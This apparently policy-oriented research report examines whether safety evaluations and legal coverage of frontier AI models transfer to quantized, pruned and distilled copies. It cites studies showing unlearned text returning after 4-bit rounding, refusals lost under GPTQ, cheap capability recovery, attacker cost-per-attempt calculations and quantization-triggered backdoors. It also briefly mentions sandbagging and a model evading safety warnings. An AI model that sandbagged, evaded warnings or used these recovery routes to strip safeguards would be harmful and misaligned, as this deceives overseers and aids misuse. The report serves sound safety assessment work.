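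California's SB 53 counts the compute used in a model's original training run, plus any the developer uses for fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes to an earlier model. A quantized copy of a frontier model therefore keeps the original's total. A student trained from fresh weights starts from zero, and the one in the example would reach about 1/550 of the law's threshold of 10²⁶ operations. SB 53 also requires a public report for a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an old one, and developers could reasonably disagree about whether rounding a model's weights to 4 bits is a substantial modification.

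New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act, a bill on frontier AI, in June 2025. The bill covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost of over $100 million. It also covered any model distilled from one of these if the student's own computation cost more than $5 million, so a student could be covered because of its teacher even if its compute total was small. The governor signed the bill in December 2025 on the understanding that amendments would bring it closer to California's law. The clause therefore shows how legislators can write such a rule, but it may not reflect what New York now requires.

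| Rule | What counts | Quantized copy of a covered model | Student with fresh weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Training, fine-tuning and generating synthetic data | Remains covered | Presumed risky only if its own total passes 10²⁵ |
| California's SB 53 | The original run and later changes | Remains covered | Covered only if its own total passes 10²⁶ |
| New York's bill of June 2025 | Training computation and its cost, with a separate rule for distillation | Remains covered | Covered if its teacher is and its own computation costs over $5 million |

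The table assumes that the original developer makes the derived model. Under the Commission's guidelines of July 2025, another company that modifies a model generally takes on a provider's duties only if the change used more than a third of the computation that went into the original.

Quantization never comes close to using a third of the original model's training compute. Training a model with 8 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens took about 7.2 × 10²³ operations, a third of which is 2.4 × 10²³. Running a typical sample of 260,000 tokens through the model to guide the rounding takes about 4 × 10¹⁵ operations, nearly 60 million times less than that third. A company that downloads an open model, rounds it to 4 bits and republishes it therefore doesn't normally take on the duty to assess it, and the original developer may not know that the copy exists.

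### What developers report about smaller models

Developers often release cheaper models alongside a large one, but they don't always explain how they made the cheaper ones. Google is unusually clear in its 2025 technical report on Gemini 2.5, which states that the company used distillation for Flash and smaller models in the series, training them on an approximation of the teacher model's token probabilities. OpenAI introduces GPT-5.6 Terra as a capable lower-cost option and GPT-5.6 Luna as its fastest and most cost-efficient model, but those descriptions would fit either a distilled model or one trained separately.

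OpenAI gave the two cheaper GPT-5.6 models the same classifications as Sol, the flagship, but adapted the safeguards to each model's capabilities. A month later, it released updated versions of Sol and Luna in ChatGPT and classified both again, with the same result. The original July versions remained in use in Codex, OpenAI's coding product, and in ChatGPT Work. For a time, "GPT-5.6 Luna" referred to two different models, so an approval that gave only the name would have been ambiguous.

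OpenAI has also reported smaller models alongside larger ones. It published its results for GPT-6.1 Terra in October 2026 in the *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). The addendum has its own sections on jailbreaks, prompt injection, false statements and deception, so OpenAI did not rely on Astra's results for everything. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers that generation's Astra and Sol together, including their evaluations for biology, cybersecurity and self-improvement. Readers of a shared report have to check which model produced each score to tell what OpenAI tested and what it assumed.

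GPT-6.1 Sol matches or comes close to the more expensive GPT-6 Astra on two tests, according to OpenAI figures reported in Digital Trends' *OpenAI’s new GPT-6.1 Sol gets surprisingly close to Astra*. The two models tie on DeepSWE, a software engineering test, where Sol costs about a fifth as much. On a test of computer use, Sol scores within 2.1 points of Astra at roughly a seventh of the cost per task.

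Sol behaves less reliably than Astra. It failed 4.3 percent of a set of computer-use safety tests, compared with 2.4 percent for Astra, and tried to get around warnings in 23.5 percent of cases, compared with 17.4 percent. Sol did much better on both measures than its predecessor, GPT-6 Sol. Digital Trends gives no indication that Sol is a distilled version of Astra, so the comparison doesn't show the effects of distillation, but it does show that two models close in capability can still need separate safety tests.

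In October 2025 Anthropic released Claude Haiku 4.5 under its ASL-2 standard, which requires lighter safeguards than the ASL-3 standard it applied to the larger Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic tested Haiku directly, so it didn't have to assume how much of a larger model's ability Haiku had kept. It concluded that Haiku posed only limited risks of helping to produce chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

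### The inheritance argument and its uses

The inheritance argument rests on three premises:

1. The derived model is no more capable than its parent.
2. The parent's evaluation found the most that anyone could get from the parent.
3. The parent's safeguards still work on the derived model.

The first premise must specify a basis for comparison, because a derived model can be weaker in a single attempt but stronger for the same money. Suppose a parent model completes a task 60 percent of the time, and its student completes it 30 percent of the time at a fifth of the cost. An attacker can then run the student five times for the price of running the parent once. If the attempts are independent and the attacker can recognise a success, the student has an 83 percent chance of succeeding at least once.

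The second premise conflicts with OpenAI's own account of testing, which treats any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what a model can do. Yet the footnote applies the result of such a round to the models made from the parent. This is defensible if the parent scored far below the threshold, because later improvements in elicitation would have to raise its score a lot to reach it. It is much harder to defend if the parent scored just below the threshold, and the footnote does not distinguish between the two cases.

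How much each premise matters depends on the decision the developer wants to justify. Developers most often want to clear a derived model because its parent was cleared. If the parent was below the threshold, the conclusion depends on the first two premises. If the parent was above the threshold and the developer approved its release because of its safeguards, the third premise is essential. The first still matters, because safeguards designed for the parent may be too weak for a more capable student.

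A developer might also relax safeguards because a derived model scored below a threshold that its parent had crossed. That decision relies only on the derived model's own tests. It is justified only if those tests measured the model's full capability and nobody can easily restore what the model lost. Zhou and colleagues repaired the 4-bit copies without retraining them, which is a reason for caution about the second condition. Anthropic's decision on Haiku also relied on the smaller model's own tests, but it didn't require anyone to claim that Haiku had lost an ability.

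In the third use, a developer could test a compressed copy to save money and then clear the full-size parent on the results. This works only if the parent is no more capable than the copy, which reverses the first premise and is usually false. Suppose the cut-off is 50 percent and the parent would score 55. A copy that keeps 85 percent of the parent's score gets about 47, so the developer wrongly clears the parent. If the copy scores above the cut-off, however, the parent very probably would too, so testing the copy can justify stronger safeguards for the parent but can't justify clearing it.

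## Whether a derived model can do more than its parent's evaluation showed

The first two premises of the inheritance argument are that a derived model is no more capable than its parent and that the evaluation found the parent's full capability. Both have good support for quantized and pruned models. In most measurements, compressed copies score at or below their parents. If a parent scored below a threshold at 16 bits, a copy whose performance has collapsed at 2 bits is further below it, so the parent's clearance still applies to the copy.

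A compressed copy gets its capabilities from its parent. If it scores higher than the parent did, and chance doesn't explain the difference, the parent probably already had the ability and the testers missed it. This reasoning doesn't apply to student models trained by distillation, which learn from new text and can surpass their teachers.

### Knowledge that returns after rounding

The clearest exception involves unlearning. In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) started with models that had memorised BBC news articles or the Harry Potter novels, and trained them to forget the text. They used gradient ascent, which trains a model to give the unwanted text a lower probability, and negative preference optimisation (NPO), a gentler procedure with the same aim. They applied each procedure alone, with extra training on text the model should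 keep, and with training to match the original model's probabilities on that text, for a total of six methods.

The researchers then rounded the weights and tested the copies. The table shows how closely the models' continuations of passages from the novels matched the real text, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Model | Full precision | 8 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, before unlearning | 99.8 | 99.0 | 85.3 |
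| Gradient ascent, extra training | 0.0 | 0.8 | 17.9 |
| Gradient ascent, matched probabilities | 13.0 | 12.4 | 75.6 |
| NPO, extra training | 0.4 | 0.9 | 66.0 |
| NPO, matched probabilities | 12.4 | 11.7 | 70.9 |

At full precision, the four unlearned models looked as if they had never been trained on the novels, since a model trained without them scored 14.3. Rounding to 8 bits changed little, but at 4 bits three of the four could again reproduce much of the text. The fourth, unlearned with gradient ascent alone, could not, but only because the unlearning had ruined it, and it also scored zero on the material it should have kept. On the news articles, GPTQ and AWQ gave almost the same results as simple rounding.

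Averaged over the methods that protected other knowledge, the models retained 21 percent of the unwanted knowledge before 4-bit rounding and 83 percent after it. The second figure appears to be measured against the 4-bit original instead of the unrounded one. For the gradient-ascent model that rose from 13.0 to 75.6, Zhang and colleagues give retention as 13 percent before rounding and about 89 percent after, which fits only if they divided the later score by the 4-bit original's 85.3. Measured against the unrounded original, this model's retention after rounding was 76 percent. In *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction*, Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026) report an average rise on the news articles from 13 to 54 percent. Their scores for these methods are identical to the earlier ones, so the lower figure comes from a different calculation,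 not a new experiment. On either calculation, the 4-bit copy can do something its parent could not do in the test.

The usual explanation is that unlearning changes the weights only slightly, because larger changes would damage the rest of the model. For example, the earlier weight of 0.37 is in a group with a 4-bit scale of 0.10. If unlearning lowers the weight to 0.36, both values round to 4 and become 0.40, so the change is lost. At 8 bits the stored value goes from 67 to 65, so the change is kept. When most changes are lost, the 4-bit copy of the unlearned model is nearly the same as a 4-bit copy of the original, which retains the text.

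This explanation may be incomplete. If the weights are spread evenly between levels, an edit of 0.01 pushes about one weight in ten across a rounding boundary, and that weight moves by a full 0.10. Rounding therefore scatters the edit more than it erases it. Wang and colleagues add that the forgetting works only within a narrow range of weight values. Rounding pushes the model out of this range but does less damage to the model's other knowledge.

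Both explanations suggest ways to make unlearning survive rounding. Abitante, Pasquali and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation*, train a small set of added weights at a higher learning rate and merge them into the model before rounding, which makes the edits large enough to survive. Wang and colleagues simulate the rounding during unlearning. On the news articles, their method lowered one 4-bit model's score on questions about the unwanted material from 50.9 to 33.0, about the same as a model that had never seen the articles. The 4-bit model's score on material it should have kept also fell, from 45.8 to 38.9.

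Memorised novels don't represent dangerous capabilities well, and the evidence on hazardous knowledge is more reassuring. *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared the Harry Potter test with WMDP, a multiple-choice test of knowledge that could help someone build weapons. Guessing on WMDP would score about 25 percent. Rounding to 4 bits raised the NPO model's score on the novels from 2.1 to 30.3, but its WMDP accuracy was 28 percent at every precision. With RMU, a method that disrupts the model's internal states when it reads the unwanted material, WMDP accuracy went from 27 to 26 percent. The two tests differ in material, training and scoring, so the comparison doesn't show why the knowledge returned in one and not in the other.

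Other papers report similar results. *RepSelect* (2026) and *KUDA* (2026) each propose an unlearning method and report that almost no hazardous knowledge returns when the model is quantized to 4 bits. *LLM Unlearning via Neural Activation Redirection* (2025) reports a slight return in a Llama 2 model, no change in a Gemma model and more forgetting in a Qwen model. Each of the three papers tested its own method, so the results may not apply to the method a particular developer uses. *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* (2026) covers 150 unlearned models and separates those that regained knowledge at 4 bits from those that lost more of it. On some measures, scores fell in many of the models.

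Fine-tuning is a much stronger test for removed knowledge than quantization. When Fan and colleagues repeated their comparison on Qwen2.5-14B, the unlearned models scored 36 percent (NPO) and 32 percent (RMU) on the hazardous questions. After quantization they scored 36 and 29 percent, but fine-tuning the unlearned models on the removed material raised their scores to 69 and 79 percent. *RepSelect* also found no attack stronger than fine-tuning for any method it tested. An evaluation of the parent that includes fine-tuning will therefore probably reveal any hazardous knowledge that quantization could bring back, while one that only puts questions to an unlearned model may miss it.

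Adding noise to a model's weights can also raise its score if it was underperforming on purpose.

### How much capability comes back after a collapse

When compression lowers a model's capability, a developer can safely relax safeguards only if the lost capability is hard to restore. But better quantization or brief retraining can restore much of it.

Phi-4-mini, a model with 3.8 billion weights, averages 71.0 percent on seven question-answering tests at 16 bits. In *Beyond 4 bits*, Sukthanker, Grazzi and colleagues (2026) rounded its weights individually to 2 bits with standard methods, and accuracy fell to about 29 percent, the level of guessing. With vector quantization, which replaces several weights at once with the closest entry in a learned list called a codebook, the same model scored 61.8 percent at 2 bits.

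Vector quantization does less damage because it rounds several weights together instead of limiting every weight to the same few levels. Eight weights at 2 bits each share 16 bits, enough for 65,536 combinations, and the codebook can hold the combinations that fit the model best. In Llama-3.1-8B, the squared rounding error was 25 percent of the weights' squared size with ordinary rounding in groups of 128, 11.8 percent with the best levels for individual weights, and 8.0 percent with a codebook that covered eight weights at a time.

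Sukthanker and colleagues then briefly trained the codebook to match the 16-bit original, which raised Phi-4-mini's accuracy to 63.8 percent. With chance at 29 percent, retained capability was:

(63.8 − 29) / (71.0 − 29) = 0.83

It was about zero with individually rounded weights, so on these tests the better method avoided the sharp drop at 2 bits. The whole procedure took about 8.3 × 10¹⁸ operations, or roughly six hours on a graphics processor that sustains 400 trillion operations per second.

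Recovery was less even on reasoning and coding tests that require written answers. Under 2-bit vector quantization, Phi-4-mini kept 51 percent of its average score on these tests, Llama-3.1-8B kept 62 percent, and Qwen3-30B-A3B, the largest of the three, kept all of it. *Extreme Low-Bit Inference in Reasoning Models* (2026) describes 2-bit models that fail to find a path to the solution or to commit to an answer, and notes that better quantization might partly prevent these failures.

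Outsiders can also produce a better compressed copy than the original developer's. *QUASAR* (Counathe, Athiwaratkun and colleagues, 2026) simulated the rounding during training so that the model's weights adapted to low precision. After about 600 million tokens of training, its 4-bit version of Google's Gemma-4 E4B scored 1.8 points higher on average than the 4-bit version Google released. A developer that judges risk from its own compressed version could therefore underestimate the capability of versions others make from the same parent.

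*Quantization-Aware Distillation for NVFP4 Inference Accuracy Recovery* (2026) reports that 4-bit models regained nearly the accuracy of their 16-bit originals when trained to match them, and that the method also worked when the training text covered only some of the relevant subjects. Someone who wanted to restore a compressed model's knowledge of biology might therefore not need a large collection of biology texts, though the tests did not measure dangerous knowledge.

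Pruned models can recover with just as little compute. In *A Free Lunch in LLM Compression*, Wagner, Roux and colleagues (2025) pruned two models with Wanda and repaired them in two ways. Local reconstruction trains one block of the pruned model at a time to reproduce the original's internal activations. Fine-tuning trains the model as a whole on ordinary text, though here it adjusted only a small set of added weights. The times are for data-centre graphics processors.

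| Model and pruning | After pruning | After local reconstruction | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3-8B, half the weights removed | 56.6% | 58.2% (1.4 hours) | 58.1% (19 hours) |
| Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, 2:4 pattern | 59.6% | 64.2% (1.5 hours) | 64.0% (196 hours) |

Reconstruction also lowered the Qwen model's loss on ordinary text by 0.58 nats, a larger improvement than the gain in accuracy suggests. The choice of pruning method mattered less after reconstruction, especially in larger models. A collapse in performance after crude pruning is therefore weak evidence about what the same pruned model could do with a little more work.

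A capability can even disappear completely and then return in full. In *A Closed-Loop Evaluation of Capability Loss and Recovery in Compressed Driving Policies*, Irfan, Khatim and Arief (2026) removed 92 percent of the weights from a small network that steers a simulated car, and it then failed all five driving tasks. Distillation from the original network restored all five when the training examples covered every task, but only some when the examples covered a narrower set. Rounding the repaired network's weights to 8 bits made it fail some of the tasks again, although the same rounding had not done this to the original network. The original had only 74,000 weights, so the result shows that such a recovery is possible but is little evidence of how often it happens in language models.

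### What an attacker needs for recovery

Most of these repairs require access to the original model. Someone who has the original can use it directly, unless it is too large or too expensive for them to run. In that case, they could repair the compressed copy instead, so its low score offers no protection against them.

If the developer publishes only the compressed copy, recovery is harder. Wagner and colleagues' fine-tuning didn't need the original and worked about as well as reconstruction, but it took 14 to 130 times as long. *COMPACT* (2025) reports a less favourable result for a Qwen model with 500 million weights, about 35 percent of which had been pruned. Training on 900 million tokens generated by the original model raised scores on every test, while training on the same amount of web text did not raise scores on exam questions or school mathematics. An attacker could also use a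 different capable model as the teacher, but the result would then partly be a distillation of that model.

If the developer keeps both models on its own servers, outsiders can't retrain either one. They can still give the derived model tools, write better prompts or make more attempts, so the developer has to test those methods.

A score just past a cliff therefore applies only to that copy, compression method and test, and doesn't set an upper limit on the capability someone could obtain. When outsiders have the original weights, the best estimate of that limit is the parent's score under strong elicitation. When they have only the compressed weights, the limit lies between the copy's score and the parent's, or above both if they add new training. Computation collapse at 2 bits makes recovery harder, since the simple repairs that Zhou, Cao and colleagues tried at that precision failed.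 Retraining, or quantizing the parent again with a better method, could still recover the capability.

### More attempts for the same money

Like the cheaper student described earlier, a compressed copy can be weaker than its parent in a single attempt but more useful to an attacker on a fixed budget. Suppose compression cuts the success rate from 10 to 6 percent and the cost per attempt to a quarter. Four attempts with the copy then cost the same as one with the parent:

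chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − 0.06)⁴ = 0.22

For the same money, using the copy instead of the parent raises the attacker's chance of success from 10 to 22 percent. The copy would still match the parent if its success rate per attempt fell as low as 2.6 percent. The copy is also better on a larger budget, where sixteen attempts with it would give a 63 percent chance of at least one success, compared with 34 percent for four attempts with the parent.

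The calculation assumes that the attempts are independent, but a model often fails the same task for the same reason each time. Suppose the copy always fails 90 percent of tasks and succeeds in 60 percent of its attempts at the rest. Its average success rate is still 6 percent, but with four attempts at each task it solves only 9.7 percent of them, so it no longer has an advantage over a single attempt with the parent.

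The attacker must also be able to recognise a success. A cyberattacker can run an exploit on a private copy of the target software, which is quick and cheap. Checking a laboratory protocol can take weeks and require expensive materials. If each check costs as much as one attempt with the parent, the money for one checked attempt with the parent buys only 1.6 checked attempts with the copy, and the chance of success is 9.4 percent. Repeated attempts are therefore a more serious concern for cybersecurity than for biology. Even in cybersecurity, failed attempts on a live target may alert its defenders.

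The assumption that compression cuts the cost to a quarter is optimistic in many cases. Going from 16 bits to 4 saves about three quarters of the memory for weights, but cost also depends on speed, and many parents already run at 8 bits. According to *Beyond Output Matching* (2026), 8-bit weights take about 1.8 times as much memory as NVIDIA's 4-bit NVFP4 format, and 4-bit models can generate text two to three times as fast. If cost falls in line with speed, the attacker gets two or three attempts for the price of one, with a combined 12 to 17 percent chance of success. The saving shrinks further if the copy writes longer answers, and Sukthanker and colleagues describe reasoning models that overthink and repeat themselves at low precision.

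Even under less generous assumptions, a threshold on what attackers can achieve must account for cost. Evaluators can partly do so by giving the parent repeated attempts. With five independent attempts per task, the parent's success rate rises from 10 to 41 percent, well above the copy's 22 percent. An attacker would need nine attempts with the copy to exceed 41 percent, and those would cost slightly more than two attempts with the parent. Testing the parent with five attempts therefore covers an attacker with a very small budget, but not one who can pay for dozens of attempts.

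### Copies that run on ordinary hardware

Compression also lets more people run a model. At 16 bits, the weights of Qwen3-30B-A3B take up about 61 gigabytes, so running it requires data-centre hardware or a very well-equipped workstation. Sukthanker and colleagues estimate 15.3 gigabytes at 4 bits and 7.6 gigabytes at 2 bits. The weights of the 2-bit model, which kept its full average score on written-answer tests, fit in the memory of many laptops.

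Wider access can change how much harm a given score on a capability evaluation implies, even though it doesn't raise the score. A person running a model at home needs no account, leaves no record with a provider and can make as many attempts as the machine allows. The developer can't withdraw the copy. If the parent's weights are already public, a well-funded attacker gains little from a smaller model that runs at home, because they could have run the parent on a rented server. People with little money, or with a reason to avoid renting a server, gain the most.

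The risk from compressing open models depends on how far they trail the strongest closed ones. Quantizing an open model doesn't close that gap, because the copy starts from its parent's abilities. If the best open parent is far below a threshold, smaller copies spread a capability that isn't yet dangerous. Once an open parent reaches the threshold, each further reduction in memory lets more people run a model with a dangerous capability. A general ranking of models can't show which case applies, because an open model may trail in most subjects but be close to the best closed ones in cybersecurity or biology.

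### When the compressed copy understates the parent

Developers who test a compressed copy to save money can underestimate the parent model's capabilities, as can outside evaluators who lack the hardware to run an open model at full precision.

Fan and colleagues used RMU to make a model unlearn the Harry Potter novels. It then scored 24.4 on questions about the novels at full precision but only 8.2 at 4 bits, so someone who tested only the 4-bit copy would greatly overestimate how well the unlearning had worked. The score on material the model should have kept also fell, from 59.6 at full precision to 25.8 at 4 bits, which suggests that rounding damaged the model generally rather than removing the unwanted knowledge in particular.

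A tester can't reliably correct for this by scaling up the copy's score. Sukthanker and colleagues' 2-bit copies kept between 51 and 100 percent of their parents' scores on written-answer tests. If a similar copy scored 40 percent, the parent's score could be from 40 to 78 percent. To narrow that range, the tester would need to know how much this copy had lost on this test, which means testing the parent.

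### What the argument can justify

Developers can reasonably clear a quantized or pruned copy based on its parent's evaluation if the parent scored far below the threshold. That evaluation should include fine-tuning if outsiders will have the weights, and enough repeated attempts to account for the copy being cheaper to run. A copy needs its own tests if its parent scored just below the threshold or was cleared only after unlearning. The WMDP results suggest that unlearned dangerous knowledge usually doesn't return after quantization, but the tests on novels and news articles show that developers can't assume this.

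The argument for relaxing safeguards because a compressed or distilled copy scored lower than its parent is much weaker. If outsiders can get the parent's weights, the drop in capability gives almost no protection. If they can get only the copy's weights, the developer has to show that serious attempts to restore the capability failed, including attempts with a better teacher model and more training. The argument is strongest when both models stay on the developer's servers and the copy remains well below the threshold even with tools and many attempts. Approval to relax safeguards should then cover only that copy and that form of deployment, and it should lapse if the weights leak.

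Tests on a compressed copy can indicate that the full-size parent needs stronger safeguards, but they can't rule out that need, because the copy may have lost capabilities that the parent still has. A wider safety margin doesn't solve this problem while nobody knows how much the copy has lost.

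## Whether safeguards survive compression

A developer may release a model that has crossed a capability threshold if its safeguards make misuse unlikely enough, as OpenAI did with GPT-6 Astra. The third premise of the inheritance argument is that these safeguards still work in the derived model. If they don't, the parent model's approval doesn't carry over.

Compression can damage a model's capability, its refusals or both. If a compressed copy loses its refusals but keeps its capability, an attacker gets the parent model's dangerous knowledge without the safeguard that justified the parent's release. A copy that loses both is less dangerous because it is of little use to an attacker.

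Refusal training changes the weights, so rounding or pruning can undo some of it. Filters and monitoring usually run as separate software, so they keep working if the developer runs a compressed copy in the same service. People who download a model's weights run it without the developer's filters or monitoring, so its refusals are often the only safeguard left.

### Measuring capability and willingness separately

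A capability test alone can't show that a model has stopped refusing, and a refusal test alone can't show whether its answers would help anyone. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, therefore measured the two separately. For capability they used WMDP, the multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge. They compared the probabilities a model gave to the letters A to D instead of waiting for a written answer, so a refusal couldn't pass for ignorance. For willingness they wrote more than 1,100 harmful requests about biological weapons, chemical weapons and cyberattacks, and an automated grader judged whether the model complied. They then multiplied the results:

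effective dangerous capability = accuracy × compliance rate

In the Llama 3 family, accuracy on the biology questions rose from about 55 percent in the smallest model to 85 percent in the largest. Most of the original models complied with fewer than 5 percent of the harmful biology requests. Removing the refusals, either by fine-tuning or by editing the weights directly, raised compliance to as much as 95 percent and barely changed accuracy.

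None of these removal methods was compression, but the same calculation works for a compressed copy. The numbers below are invented, and the last column subtracts the points a model would earn by guessing.

| Model | Accuracy | Compliance | Product | Product without guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parent | 80% | 5% | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Copy that lost only its refusals | 78% | 60% | 0.47 | 0.42 |
| Copy that lost both | 25% | 60% | 0.15 | 0 |

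Dombrowski and colleagues use raw accuracy in their product, so a copy that answers at random can score higher than its capable parent. Subtracting the points earned by guessing corrects this. They also warn that the product may overstate the danger if a model answers harmful requests less accurately than harmless quiz questions.

### Quality checks that miss lost refusals

Developers often check a quantized model's general quality and may reduce or postpone safety tests if the quality looks good. Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, tested this shortcut on 51 configurations of six models from four families, the largest with about 7 billion weights. Six configurations were baselines and the other 45 were compressed copies. Of these copies, 34 were in GGUF, a file format common on personal computers, at roughly 2 to 8 bits per weight, and 11 were made with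 AWQ or GPTQ at 4 bits.

Kadadekar measured quality mainly by how closely a model's text matched reference answers. A copy counted as a "hidden danger" if its quality stayed within 2 points of the baseline, or improved, while its refusals of harmful requests fell by at least 10 points. Nine copies met this definition, seven of them made with AWQ or GPTQ, and a tenth narrowly missed it on quality. In the worst case, a GPTQ copy of Llama-3.2-1B gained 8.5 points in quality and lost 68 points in refusals. A GPTQ copy of Mistral-7B lost 12 points in refusals while its quality barely changed.

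Better quality didn't reliably go with better safety either. Kadadekar compared 36 pairs of quality and safety measures, and in every pair the correlation was positive for some models and negative for others. Each model had only a few compressed versions, so the individual correlations are weak evidence. The ten copies that lost refusals without an obvious loss of quality are stronger evidence against inferring safety from quality.

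This doesn't show that the ten copies kept a dangerous capability. Text can resemble a reference answer without showing much knowledge, and Llama-3.2-1B is probably too small to cross a capability threshold. The size of the loss also depends on how testers count refusals. A 3-bit copy of Llama-3.2-1B lost 13.6 points by the measure used to classify it, but no 3-bit copy changed by more than 8.2 points when an AI model judged the answers. The largest losses remain under either count. A second AI judge, Claude Sonnet 4, relabelled 11,470 answers, and all ten classifications stayed the same.

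Kadadekar also built a screening index from the wording of refusals. Copies that refused less tended to open their refusals in more varied ways and make them longer. The index adds up four such changes:

index = Σ weight × (size of the change, scaled from 0 to 1)

The weights reflect how strongly each change correlated with lost refusals. With a cut-off of 0.10, the index put 23 of the 45 copies in a low-risk group and flagged all ten of the problem copies for full safety tests. The cut-off and the features were chosen using the same 45 copies, so these results probably overstate its accuracy. Kadadekar says that the index needs recalibrating for other kinds of model and that a low score doesn't certify a copy as safe. Calculating the index also requires testers to put harmful requests to both the copy and its baseline, which is much of the work of a refusal test.

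Accidental damage isn't the only risk, because someone can deliberately build a model that behaves well at full precision and harmfully once quantized.

### Compression that leaves refusals intact

Milder quantization did little harm in the same study. Refusal rates, as judged by the AI grader, changed by no more than 2.7 points in the 16 GGUF copies at roughly 8, 6 and 5 bits and in the six at 4 bits. However, Kadadekar rejected one of the 4-bit copies after the full set of safety checks.

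Von Rad and colleagues compared more kinds of compression, testing seven methods on more than 40 datasets. They scored each method on performance, reliability and efficiency. Performance included knowledge, reasoning, multilingual ability and following instructions. Reliability included truthfulness, safety, fairness, robustness, privacy and ethics. Efficiency included speed, memory and the resources needed to make the compressed model.

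Their safety score combines resistance to jailbreaks (prompts meant to bypass refusals), refusal of harmful requests and the ability to recognise harmless requests that sound dangerous. The table gives scores as percentages of the original model's. SparseGPT is another pruning method, SmoothQuant rounds both weights and activations to 8 bits, and Low-Rank Clone combines a gentler form of pruning with distillation. Of the two Minitron students, one comes from removing layers (depth) and the other from removing units within layers (width).

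| Method | Llama knowledge | Llama safety | Qwen knowledge | Qwen safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothQuant, 8 bits | 97.2 | 101.9 | 99.5 | 96.3 |
| AWQ, 4 bits | 99.8 | 98.0 | 99.0 | 93.1 |
| GPTQ, 4 bits | 99.9 | 84.4 | 99.1 | 86.8 |
| Wanda, half the weights removed | 83.7 | 100.7 | 90.4 | 76.7 |
| SparseGPT, half the weights removed | 85.5 | 100.9 | 93.4 | 78.3 |
| Minitron, depth | 92.3 | 86.4 | – | – |
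| Minitron, width | 95.1 | 84.2 | – | – |
| Low-Rank Clone | – | – | 91.9 | 71.9 |

Compression with GPTQ left Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B with over 99 percent of their knowledge but lowered their safety scores by 13 to 16 percent. Of the results, this one matters most for a capability threshold. AWQ kept much more of the safety score at the same number of bits. Pruning left Llama's score intact but cut Qwen's by more than a fifth, so a developer can't assume that a method that preserves one model's safeguards will preserve another's.

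Overall performance had almost no correlation with safety, at −0.04 across 17 combinations of model and method, but a sample this small can't rule out a moderate correlation in either direction. The safety score also gives credit for not refusing harmless requests, so a compressed model that becomes more willing to answer everything can gain points that offset those it loses by refusing fewer harmful requests.

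### Recognising danger before answering

A model may stop refusing because it no longer recognises a dangerous request, or because it recognises the danger and answers anyway. Prosvirnin, Minchenkov and colleagues (2026), in *Silent Alarm*, tested for this difference in six models at 16, 8 and 4 bits. They used a relative of the logit lens to list the 100 highest-ranked tokens at each layer just before the model began its answer, and counted the words among them linked to danger or refusal.

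The researchers compared the counts for 313 harmful requests with those for 320 harmless requests that contained alarming words. Their main measure is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful request produces a higher count than a randomly chosen harmless one. A value of 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 means none. At full precision, four of the models scored about 0.97 or 0.98.

At 8 bits, the measure changed by no more than 0.011 in any model. The effects at 4 bits were uneven (last column of the table). The other columns give the share of harmful requests that received an answer the grader counted as harmful.

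| Model | Harmful answers, 16 bits | Harmful answers, 8 bits | Harmful answers, 4 bits | Change in danger recognition, 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 2.2% | 0.3% | 2.2% | 0.000 |
| Qwen3-8B | 6.7% | 7.3% | 5.4% | −0.006 |
| Qwen3-4B | 4.8% | 3.8% | 4.8% | −0.004 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 20.4% | 20.1% | 18.8% | −0.041 |
| Qwen3-4B, extra safety training | 34.5% | 37.4% | 32.9% | +0.003 |
| Qwen3-4B, refusals removed | 90.4% | 89.8% | 87.5% | +0.086 |

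No model gave more harmful answers at 4 bits than at 16. The high rate of harmful answers for the model with extra safety training probably overstates its danger, because the model tends to offer a safe alternative instead of refusing outright, and the grader may count these longer replies as harmful.

Someone had edited the last model's weights to remove its refusals, and rounding them to 4 bits slightly restored the model's recognition of danger. Prosvirnin and colleagues suggest that rounding erased part of that edit. This resembles the return of unlearned text in Zhang and colleagues' experiments, except that here the partly erased edit had made the model more dangerous.

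In three Qwen models, words linked to compliance also shifted towards harmful requests when the models were quantized to 4 bits. The researchers call greater compliance with dangerous requests the main vulnerability of quantized models, but their behavioural results don't show it. The shift might still matter under attacks stronger than the 313 fixed requests used in the tests.

In Kadadekar's study, internal measurements were no better at predicting behaviour. Researchers can estimate a "refusal direction", a pattern in a model's activations that separates requests it refuses from ones it answers. This direction was nearly the same in every AWQ and GPTQ copy as in the original, even when refusals had collapsed. The neurons most associated with safety had 1.39 times as much rounding error as the others, but the dangerous copies did not show this difference any more than the rest did.

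The two studies' results at 4 bits may differ partly because of their quantization methods. AWQ and GPTQ rely on sample text, which may contain too few refusals for these methods to preserve that behavior, while the 4-bit format in *Silent Alarm* uses no sample text. This can't be the whole explanation, since AWQ did well in the tests by von Rad and colleagues. None of these studies isolated the effect of the sample text on refusals.

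### Students that learn answers but not refusals

Distillation creates a different problem, because the student learns only from the examples it receives. If someone collects a teacher's useful answers and leaves out its refusals, the student sees no examples of refusal. A student that starts from random weights may then never learn to refuse. One that starts from a safety-trained model already refuses some requests, but further training can weaken that behavior.

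*Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports this kind of erosion across several model families. Distillation on harmless tasks made students better at those tasks but more likely to comply with harmful requests. The prompt template, the fixed text placed around each training example, worsened the erosion. The experiments relied on automated judges and trained only a small set of added weights, so the size of the effect may differ when a developer retrains the whole student.

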